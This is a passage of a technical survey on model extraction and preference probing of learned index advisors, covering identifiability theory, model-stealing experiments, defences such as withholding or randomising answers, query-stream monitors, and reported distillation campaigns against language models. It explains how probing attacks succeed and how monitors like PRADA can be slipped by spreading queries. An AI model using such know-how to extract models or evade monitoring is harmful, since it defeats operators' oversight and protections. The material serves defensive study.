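Sometimes the answers reveal a model completely. A logistic regression with d inputs has d weights and a constant, and its output is a probability p. The logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), equals the weighted sum of the inputs plus the constant. Each query therefore gives one linear equation, and, as *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) explains, d + 1 random queries are almost always enough to solve for the weights and the constant. With one input, a probability of 0.50 at x = 0 and 0.73 at x = 1 gives a constant of 0 and a weight of about 1. Tramèr and colleagues used such equations in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* to make near-perfect copies of simple models.

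The attack depends on detailed numerical answers and a known formula, and someone probing an advisor's preferences usually has neither. An advisor that ranks three options by hidden weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 makes the same recommendations as one that uses weights of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. If the weights affect only the order, nobody can tell the two advisors apart, however many answers they collect. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it, and these weights are only partly identifiable.

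*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out what an observer cannot learn about an agent's goals from its behaviour. In the paper's setting, an agent moves between a finite number of states by taking actions, and a reward function assigns a number to every move. The observer has unlimited data and knows how the agent's behaviour depends on the rewards.

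| What the observer sees | What stays unknown about the rewards |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Everything that does not affect which actions are best |
| Error-free comparisons between stretches of behaviour | At least the scale; in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and their signs |
| Comparisons with errors that follow a known formula | Only the rewards for impossible moves |

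Surprisingly, comparisons with errors reveal more than comparisons without them. The formula gives the probability of preferring stretch 2 to stretch 1 as

exp(β·G2) / (exp(β·G1) + exp(β·G2)),

where G1 and G2 are the total rewards and β controls how rare the errors are. With β = 1, the better stretch wins 73% of the time if it is ahead by 1, and 88% of the time if it is ahead by 2. Without errors it wins every time in both cases, so the size of the lead never shows. Any single noisy answer is still less informative, and it takes many repetitions to measure the frequencies. This is also why Buecheler and colleagues needed their price test when a shopping agent chose a product nearly 100% of the time. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the errors, which an observer rarely knows.

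Missing information matters only if it affects what the observer wants to do. Skalse and colleagues consider data sufficient for a task if all reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result. PIPA's attack needs only three groups of columns, so it can work without the weights. An auditor who wants to predict the advisor's recommendations for a new workload needs to know much more.

Predictions for new conditions are especially risky. Suppose an action leads to outcome 1 or outcome 2 with equal probability, and the true rewards are 1 and 0, for an average of 0.5. Rewards of 10 and −9 would give the same average and the same behaviour, so an observer can't tell them apart. If the environment changes so that the action always leads to outcome 1, the true reward is 1, but the observer may expect 10. Skalse and colleagues prove that the inferred average rewards can be wrong by any amount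 wherever the odds of the outcomes change. The result requires rewards that depend on the outcome as well as the action. It applies to most ways of observing an agent's choices, though data from several different environments can reduce the uncertainty.

An index prober's situation is only partly similar. The designers of learned index advisors have generally published their reward functions, so the prober does not have to infer them, but it still has to infer what an advisor learned from them in training. The same problem does arise when someone applies a ranking based on invented queries to real ones.

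### How much faithful copies differ

Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, measured a related kind of uncertainty in copied models. They trained a target classifier on each of seven datasets and copied it with two attacks, one of them Knockoff Nets. They then used dropout, which randomly switched off 1–10% of a copy's units, to make thousands of slightly different versions of each copy. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which a copy and the target agree. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one version disagrees with the unmodified copy. Discrepancy is the largest share on which any single version disagrees with it.

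On three prediction tasks with US census data, the Knockoff Nets copies had a fidelity above 0.91, yet ambiguity ranged from 20% to 100% across both attacks. For classifiers of chest X-rays, fidelity stayed near 0.96, while ambiguity rose from about 30% to more than 70% as the dropout rate increased. For a language model that classified financial news by sentiment, fidelity was 0.92–0.94, and ambiguity rose from about 15% to between 77% and 87%. On some census tasks, the copies also differed in how equally they treated Black and white people. An auditor who tests only one copy for fairness may therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the target.

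The ambiguity figures are less alarming than they sound, because ambiguity grows with the number of versions. If each of 5,000 versions disagreed with the original copy on a different random 0.1% of inputs, ambiguity would exceed 99%. Discrepancy better indicates how wrong any one copy might be, and it was much lower, at most about 10% on the income task at low dropout rates and below 4.4% on the X-rays. Baltz and colleagues consider their estimates conservative because all the versions in each attack came from a single copy, and independently trained copies with other designs would probably differ more. But dropout also made some versions less faithful to the target, so not all of them fit the attacker's data equally well.

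A prober can guard against this by fitting several models to the answers it has collected and reporting only the preferences they share. With PIPA's score, it could repeatedly draw 20 rounds at random from the 20 it has, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the ranking each time. If a column keeps changing groups, the answers do not establish which group it belongs in.

### What the prober already knows

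Several models can fit the same answers, so the result depends partly on what the prober already knows. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) tested how much of an extraction attack's success comes from such knowledge. Their main targets were an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a language model trained on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The basic attacker had a random share of the target's training examples, without labels, and submitted only those. Other attackers added examples from elsewhere until they had made as many queries as there were training examples. The target answered each query with a probability for every class.

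| | CIFAR-10 accuracy | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copy made with 10% of the training examples | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| Copy made with 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| Target | 95.54% | 83.64% |

Additional examples mainly helped attackers who started with few training images. On CIFAR-10, they improved the copy's performance by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the training images, and by at most 1.4% for one with half of them. The type of example also mattered a lot. When the target returned only labels, an attacker with 1% of the training images reached 26.43% by adding random noise and 68.14% by adding photographs of house numbers. When the target returned probabilities, these figures rose to 47.24% and 75.33%. For an attacker who had 10% of the training images and added random noise, probabilities improved the result by just over one point.

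Shafran and colleagues also compared random queries with the adaptive strategy from Knockoff Nets on three of that paper's original targets. The pattern was the same with both, and they conclude that prior knowledge matters more than how an attacker chooses queries. The test is imperfect because they had to rebuild the adaptive strategy themselves and left out its tree of labels. But the finding fits the original results of Orekondy and colleagues, in which adaptive choice helped most when the image collection contained the target's training images.

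If a single straight line through a known point separates two classes everywhere, a couple of queries in any region reveal it. But outside examples can fail when the boundary bends outside the region that matters, because queries there reveal only the bends. To test this, Shafran and colleagues altered the target models to give plausible but false answers to inputs on which they had low confidence. Outside examples then lost most of their value on CIFAR-10, and attackers who relied on them sometimes did worse than the basic attacker.

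The paper's cost example supports the same point. Labelling 60,000 CIFAR-10 images costs $2,400 at Amazon's listed price of 4 cents each. The paper attributes this figure to Google, whose price it gives elsewhere as $2,000. One well-known attack needs no real images but makes 20 million queries, so it saves money only if a query costs less than $0.00012. An attacker with 5% of the images makes 3,000 queries and breaks even at $0.80 per query. This second comparison overstates the attacker's advantage, because even 10% of the images produced a copy 16 points less accurate than the target.

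*Attackers Can Do Better* challenges part of this. In it, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) ran 180 attack configurations against each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, which returned only labels. One attack used generated images instead of real ones and worked with fewer queries than the target had training images. So an attacker without real data does not need millions of queries. But the generator had been trained on a huge number of pictures, so it still gave the attacker prior knowledge of what objects look like.

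Oliynyk and colleagues also found that copies reproduced the targets' correct answers much better than the targets' mistakes. Shafran and colleagues found that true labels were about as useful for training a copy as the target's own answers. Both results suggest that extraction mostly teaches the copy how to do the task. Someone probing an advisor's preferences wants to learn how it differs from other good advisors, which seems to be the hardest part to learn.

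### From images to indexes

These findings only partly carry over to index advisors. An attacker copying an image classifier has to find relevant images among an enormous number of possible ones. Shafran and colleagues estimated that only 0.00001% of random images fell within the region where the CIFAR-10 classifier's answers were meaningful, though the estimate was 59% with a different setting for the classifier's confidence. Someone probing an index advisor doesn't need to search this way, because the schema lists every column.

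But the schema does not show how people use the columns, so the prober still has to guess which ones they filter and join on, how often, and how many rows their conditions match. Not knowing this is like not knowing the training data, and it directly affects the ranking, as the example with tasks X and Y shows. If the finding about prior knowledge holds here too, a sample of real queries should help more than a clever sampling rule. Zheng and colleagues did not test this. A simple experiment would probe the same advisor once with IABART's queries and once with queries from the users' workload, for the same number of rounds, and compare both rankings with the advisor's ranking on the full workload.

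A hostile tenant may already have such a sample, because its own everyday queries probably resemble its neighbours'. PIPA's prober doesn't use this advantage, so PIPA's results may underestimate what an insider could learn. An outsider with only the schema has to guess more.

### Advisors that change during probing

All these limits assume that the advisor stays the same. Suppose the operator retrains it after round 10 of 20. An option that earned 0.4 per round before the update and 0.1 after it averages 0.25, which ranks it above an option that earned 0.2 throughout, even though the current advisor prefers the second option. Using only the latest rounds avoids this error but leaves fewer answers. If the operator retrains every ten rounds, the prober can't recover a full TPC-H order, which takes at least 15 rounds, unless most preferences stay the same after each update.

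An advisor's preferences may change when it is retrained, even if its performance hardly does. Zheng and colleagues retrained SWIRL on the normal workload after attacking it with middle-ranked columns and, separately, with low-ranked columns. The two retrained versions' savings differed by less than one percentage point, but they shared only two of their four recommended columns. The original SWIRL shared two columns with one version and three with the other. This is a single example, but it suggests that an old ranking can be partly wrong while the savings still look normal. A prober who waits too long before acting has a similar problem to the one-time attacker in *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, whose effect faded as the system adapted.

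Probing can change the advisor's preferences if the operator retrains it on recent queries. PIPA's main experiments left the probing queries, 360 per run on TPC-H, out of the retraining data. In a live system, the retraining data could include them, and because PIPA is designed to target columns with little credit, they would tend to raise those columns' credit. The risk is greater for DBAbandit, which is designed to learn from the queries it serves.

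Extraction research so far offers little help with advisors that change. *Continual Learning From a Stream of APIs* (2023) points out that existing methods copy a single fixed model, and that a copy trained on one model after another forgets the earlier ones. The paper proposes a way to prevent this. For inferring an advisor's current preferences, though, forgetting is mostly useful, because outdated answers distort the ranking. Tracking how an advisor changes would require a separate record for each version.

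The prober first has to detect the update. It can submit the same reference workload at regular intervals and start a new ranking when the recommendations change. If the advisor always gives the same answer to the same workload, any change indicates an update. A trial-based advisor's search can end differently each time, so the prober would have to repeat the reference workload beforehand to learn how much variation is normal. Checking every fifth round would use four of PIPA's 20 rounds.

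## What protects an advisor against probing

A prober needs informative answers and enough queries, and a poisoner also needs an operator who retrains the advisor on submitted queries. An operator can interfere with any of these, but there is little evidence on how well this works. Only Zheng and colleagues ran a complete probing attack against advisors with different protective features, and they measured the damage rather than the quality of the ranking. Research on restricting answers and monitoring queries mostly concerns model copying, so it applies only partly to preference probing.

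### Withholding costs and options

If the operator hides the execution costs, PIPA's prober cannot calculate rewards, but it can still count how often the advisor recommends each column. On TPC-H, a recommendation carries up to 19.1 bits and a rounded reward up to 6.7 bits, so hiding the costs removes at most about a quarter of the information. The prober can also estimate the missing costs on its own data, or time its own queries. Schuster and colleagues note that making every response take the same time would stop timing attacks, but would also remove the speed gain that justifies using machine learning.

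Hiding the recommendations is a stronger defence. Tenants need fast queries but don't need to see the recommended indexes, so the operator could show them only to administrators. Honest tenants would lose little except the chance to check the advisor's choices.

If users do need to see recommendations, the advisor can return fewer. If it returns at most one column per answer instead of four, each answer carries at most 6.0 bits. A prober would then need at least 47 rounds instead of 15 to learn the full TPC-H order, and at least 10 instead of 3 to learn PIPA's three groups. But one index usually helps users less than four do. A film recommender loses less by shortening its answers, because customers still see the top films. A list of 10 films out of 3,416 reveals the order of 34,105 pairs, about a tenth as many as a list of 100.

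An operator can withhold the probabilities that some advisors return with their answers. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, reported that OpenAI and AI21 Studio returned only the top 2% and 0.03% of their models' probabilities, respectively. They object that this deprives honest users of uncertainty estimates and makes outside scrutiny harder. Withholding probabilities also may not prevent copying. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, copied image classifiers and found that using probabilities instead of labels made almost no difference to how often the copy agreed with the original. Withholding them probably hinders someone probing for preferences more, because a probability shows directly how strong a preference is, which would otherwise take many repeated choices to estimate.

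### The price of random answers

The operator can also replace a share e of the answers with random ones. Suppose the advisor would recommend column i in a share a_i of rounds and column j in a share a_j, and that a random answer includes any given column with probability u. The prober then sees column i in a share

(1 − e)·a_i + e·u

of rounds. The term e·u is the same for both columns, so the gap between them shrinks from a_i − a_j to (1 − e)·(a_i − a_j). The number of rounds needed to separate two columns is proportional to one over the square of the gap, so it grows by a factor of roughly

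1/(1 − e)².

The factor is approximate because random answers also change the variance. The same reasoning applies to choices between two options. If an advisor chooses option 1 with probability 0.6 and coin flips replace half its answers, the prober sees option 1 chosen 55% of the time on average and needs 600 comparisons instead of 150 to keep the chance of error below 5%.

The table assumes that a random answer is worthless to honest users.

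| Share of random answers | Benefit lost by users | Factor for rounds | 20 rounds become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.2 | 25 |
| 25% | 25% | 1.8 | 36 |
| 50% | 50% | 4 | 80 |
| 90% | 90% | 100 | 2,000 |

Randomness alone is a poor tradeoff for most operators. A probing round against DQN took about a minute, so an operator who gave up half the advisor's benefit would delay the attacker by about an hour. Randomness is more useful if the operator also limits the number of workloads per user or retrains the advisor often, because the prober may then run out of rounds.

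Random answers can even help a prober who still sees the costs, because they show how well indexes work on columns the advisor would never have chosen. This doesn't reveal the advisor's preferences, but a poisoner also wants to know which indexes are useful.

A gentler method adds noise to the advisor's hidden weights, so that mainly options of similar value swap places. Users lose little, but PIPA's attack doesn't need the exact order of similar options. The noise may also reveal new information, because how often two options swap shows how far apart they are in value.

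Carefully chosen changes to a model's answers protect against copying better than random ones. The method of Mazeika and colleagues alters the probabilities that a classifier returns. It uses a substitute network in place of the attacker's unknown copy and calculates which changes would push that network's training furthest in a chosen wrong direction. It then moves probability from the classes that help least to the one that helps most, within a fixed limit. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, random noise that lowered the accuracy of the operator's classifier by 5 points left the copy with an error rate of 10.6%. An older targeted method raised this to 22.6% for the same loss of accuracy, and the new method did better still at most settings. But these methods exploit the way a neural network learns, so they would not mislead PIPA's prober in the same way, because it only averages the credits it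 observes.

### Making a recommender's lists harder to copy

A recommender returns a ranked list rather than probabilities, so it needs a different defense. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems*, train the recommender alongside a "student" model that stands in for the attacker's copy. The recommender learns both to predict customers' choices and to produce lists that the student learns poorly from.

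In each training step, the student tries to learn from the recommender's list. The method represents the list as a table of zeros and ones that shows which item is in which place, and calculates which changes to the table would increase the student's error most. For each place i on the list, let a_i be the item currently there and b_i the item that would increase the error most. If s is the recommender's own score for an item and m is a margin, the extra loss for a list of k items is

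L_swap = (1/k) · Σ max(0, s(a_i) − s(b_i) + m).

If a_i scores 2.0, b_i scores 1.2 and the margin is 0.5, that place contributes 1.3 to the sum. Training therefore raises the confusing item's score relative to the other's. The full loss is

L = L_target + L_student + λ·L_swap,

where the first two terms are the ordinary losses of the recommender and the student, and λ sets the strength of the defence. The operator discards the student after training.

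Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested their defence on two film datasets and one of computer games from the Steam store, using the copying attack of Yue and colleagues with 3,000 invented histories. They compared the defence with shuffling or reversing the top 100 items. On both film datasets, it preserved more of the recommendation quality than either alternative, and the attacker's copy made the worst recommendations. On Steam, it reduced quality slightly more than the simpler defences did, but those failed completely because the attacker's copies recommended about as well as the original or better. The paper gives most of these results only as charts.

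Shuffling protects so little because the list still shows that its 100 films rank above the other 3,316. It hides only the order of the 4,950 pairs within the list, about 1.5% of the comparisons the attacker would otherwise get, while the customer loses the entire order. Reversing the list was about as effective as the new method against 1,000 histories, but failed against 5,000.

The new method also needs tuning, since the best λ ranged from 0.001 to 1 across the three datasets with no clear pattern. More importantly for preference probing, the defence changes the recommender itself. Every customer receives the altered lists, so a prober who counts which items appear most often would still measure the deployed recommender's preferences correctly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured how well the copies recommended, not how closely they agreed with the original, so their experiments cannot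 show how much the defence would degrade a preference ranking.

### Watching the query stream

Monitoring leaves the answers unchanged for most users. *PRADA* was an early attempt to recognise model copying from the queries alone. For each new query from a client, it finds the most similar earlier query that received the same class and records the distance between them. Juuti and colleagues expected these distances to be roughly normally distributed for ordinary users. Copying attacks often generate artificial images at controlled distances from earlier ones, which produces spikes in the distribution.

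After about 100 queries, *PRADA* checks the distances with the Shapiro–Wilk test. If x_(i) is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the average and the a_i are fixed constants, the test calculates

W = (Σ a_i·x_(i))² / Σ (x_i − x̄)².

W is close to 1 for a normal distribution, and *PRADA* raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold δ. The table shows how many queries each of four attacks made before detection. The first two are by Tramèr and colleagues and by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, and the *PRADA* paper introduced the other two. The false-alarm rate is the share of blocks of 50 ordinary queries that set off at least one alarm.

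| Target and threshold | False alarms | Tramèr | Papernot | T-RND | COLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not tested |
| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 0.1% | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

The 0.1% figure does not include cars that photograph the same sign repeatedly as they approach it. These honest queries set off many false alarms at the same threshold.

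*PRADA* would probably be too slow for index advisors. Its test starts only after 100 queries. PIPA sends 18 queries per round on TPC-H, so it would pass that threshold in the sixth round, but two rounds were enough for a satisfactory attack on SWIRL. If the monitor counted each workload as one query, the test would never start. The operator would also need a measure of distance between SQL queries. For recommenders, Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that real customers behave so irregularly that it is hard to define an abnormal history.

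Later systems analyze how queries relate to one another. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the most similar earlier ones, building a graph. An attacker searching for a small change that makes a classifier mislabel a picture sends many variations of that picture, which form a dense, tree-like cluster, while ordinary queries are mostly scattered. A statistical filter first screens out most of the harmless queries, and a neural network then analyzes the shape of the suspicious clusters.

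On image classifiers, the system had a false-alarm rate of 0.04%. Attacks designed to avoid detection succeeded 4.08% of the time, compared with 77.63% and 87.72% against two earlier monitors. But if the false-alarm rate applies to single queries, a service that receives a million honest queries a day would get about 400 false alarms. The test also involved a different kind of attack. PIPA is designed to spread its queries over many columns, so they may not form clusters. The price tests on shopping agents should be easier to recognise, because they repeat the same page with small changes.

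### What model providers have reported

The largest known campaigns aim to copy language models by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) dates such campaigns back to at least late 2024. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, so a monitor that examined each account separately could easily have missed the pattern. Anthropic linked accounts by signs such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and repetitive prompts, and detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running.

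Later campaigns were larger. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes a single operation, attributed to Alibaba, with 151 million exchanges. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task. The earliest activity was in the first week of July, so the campaign may have run for weeks before OpenAI stopped it.

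Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates from early evidence that harvested data fell by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the fall to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), the classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, but Anthropic may still charge users for legitimate requests that it blocks.

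These restrictions would hardly affect a preference prober, who needs only the model's final choices. Monitoring for large numbers of queries could affect honest auditors, though. *How AI Systems Think About Education* used 102,960 calls to measure preferences, not far below the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. PIPA's 20 workloads are far too few for such monitoring to notice.

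### Design features that limit the damage

Even if the prober obtains a good ranking, the advisor's design can make that ranking less useful for poisoning. SWIRL's action masking rules out columns that do not appear in its training workloads, and Zheng and colleagues say this masking is why SWIRL resists large amounts of poison. The table gives the relative degradation on TPC-H at 10 GB, which is the damage beyond what random extra queries cause.

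| Hostile to normal queries | SWIRL | The six other advisors |
|---|---|---|
| 1:100 | 0.04 | 0.08–0.32 |
| 1:10 | 0.02 | 0.09–0.37 |
| 1:1 | 0.27 | 0.08–0.42 |
| 10:1 | 0.34 | 0.40–0.65 |
| 100:1 | 0.38 | 0.02–0.63 |

SWIRL did best at three of the five ratios. At 100:1 only the two DQN variants had lower values, because random queries harmed them almost as much as hostile ones did. The mask is a plausible reason for SWIRL's results, but no experiment switched it off, and SWIRL's training on varied workloads may also have helped.

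Filters on candidate indexes work similarly. They blocked two of the three low-ranked columns that one attack tried to promote. They offer less protection against PIPA's usual attack, because middle-ranked columns are often reasonable indexes and pass the filter. Both masks and filters can also deny honest users a useful index, especially when the workload changes.

Further trial runs take time, but they give an advisor a chance to recover. DQN, DRLindex and DBAbandit all found better indexes in later trials than in their first, and Zheng and colleagues report less degradation with more trials. But trials do not make an advisor safe. SWIRL runs no trials, and its relative degradation averaged 0.24 over the four databases in the main experiment. That was about the same as DQN's and lower than DBAbandit's 0.40–0.44 and DRLindex's 0.52–0.76, depending on the variant.

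The operator can also retrain the advisor on a clean workload. In the TPC-H example, retraining undid about three quarters of the damage that the attack with middle-ranked columns did to SWIRL. After the attack with low-ranked columns, retraining raised the saving from 15.89% to 18.58%, which undid a little under 60% of the damage. This is only one example, and it assumes that the operator knows which queries are clean. An operator who trains only on an old, trusted set avoids the poison but may miss real changes in what users need.

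An easier precaution would be to test each retrained advisor on a trusted workload before using it, and to keep the previous version if the new one does clearly worse. In PIPA's opening example, this test would have shown a 20% rise in cost. Zheng and colleagues did not try it. The test would not stop anyone from learning the advisor's preferences, which is an advantage if the prober is an honest auditor.

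### Separate advisors for separate tenants

The hostile franchisee can harm its neighbours because they all share one advisor. If each tenant had its own advisor, trained only on that tenant's queries, the franchisee could poison only its own recommendations and would learn nothing about its neighbours' workloads by probing.

Schuster and colleagues conclude that some leakage is inherent when parties who don't trust one another share a learned component. Such a component is useful because it adapts to its inputs, so one user's inputs affect what the others experience. The researchers demonstrated this with the PGM-index, a learned index structure that adapts to how stored values are distributed. The attacker owned 100 entries in the index and could look up only those. The rest of the index held one of two sets of other people's data. At one setting, lookups averaged about 330 nanoseconds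 with the first set and 276 with the second, so the attacker could tell which set was there. With an ordinary B-tree, lookups took about 185 nanoseconds with either set. The experiment reveals facts about other users' data rather than an advisor's preferences, but a shared index advisor has the same basic weakness.

Differential privacy could reduce the leakage. It limits how much any single training record can influence a model, usually by adding noise during training. Schuster and colleagues warn that its drawbacks can be large and that nobody has established how large they would be in learned systems. Differential privacy would probably hide an individual query better than a general preference, because a preference usually depends on many queries.

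Giving each tenant its own advisor means that the operator has to train and maintain many advisors, and a new tenant's advisor has little data to learn from. A compromise is to train one advisor on artificial workloads and give each tenant a separate copy, which then learns only from that tenant's queries. But if tenants share tables, an index that one tenant's advisor adds can speed up or slow down everyone's queries, so full isolation also requires separate tables.
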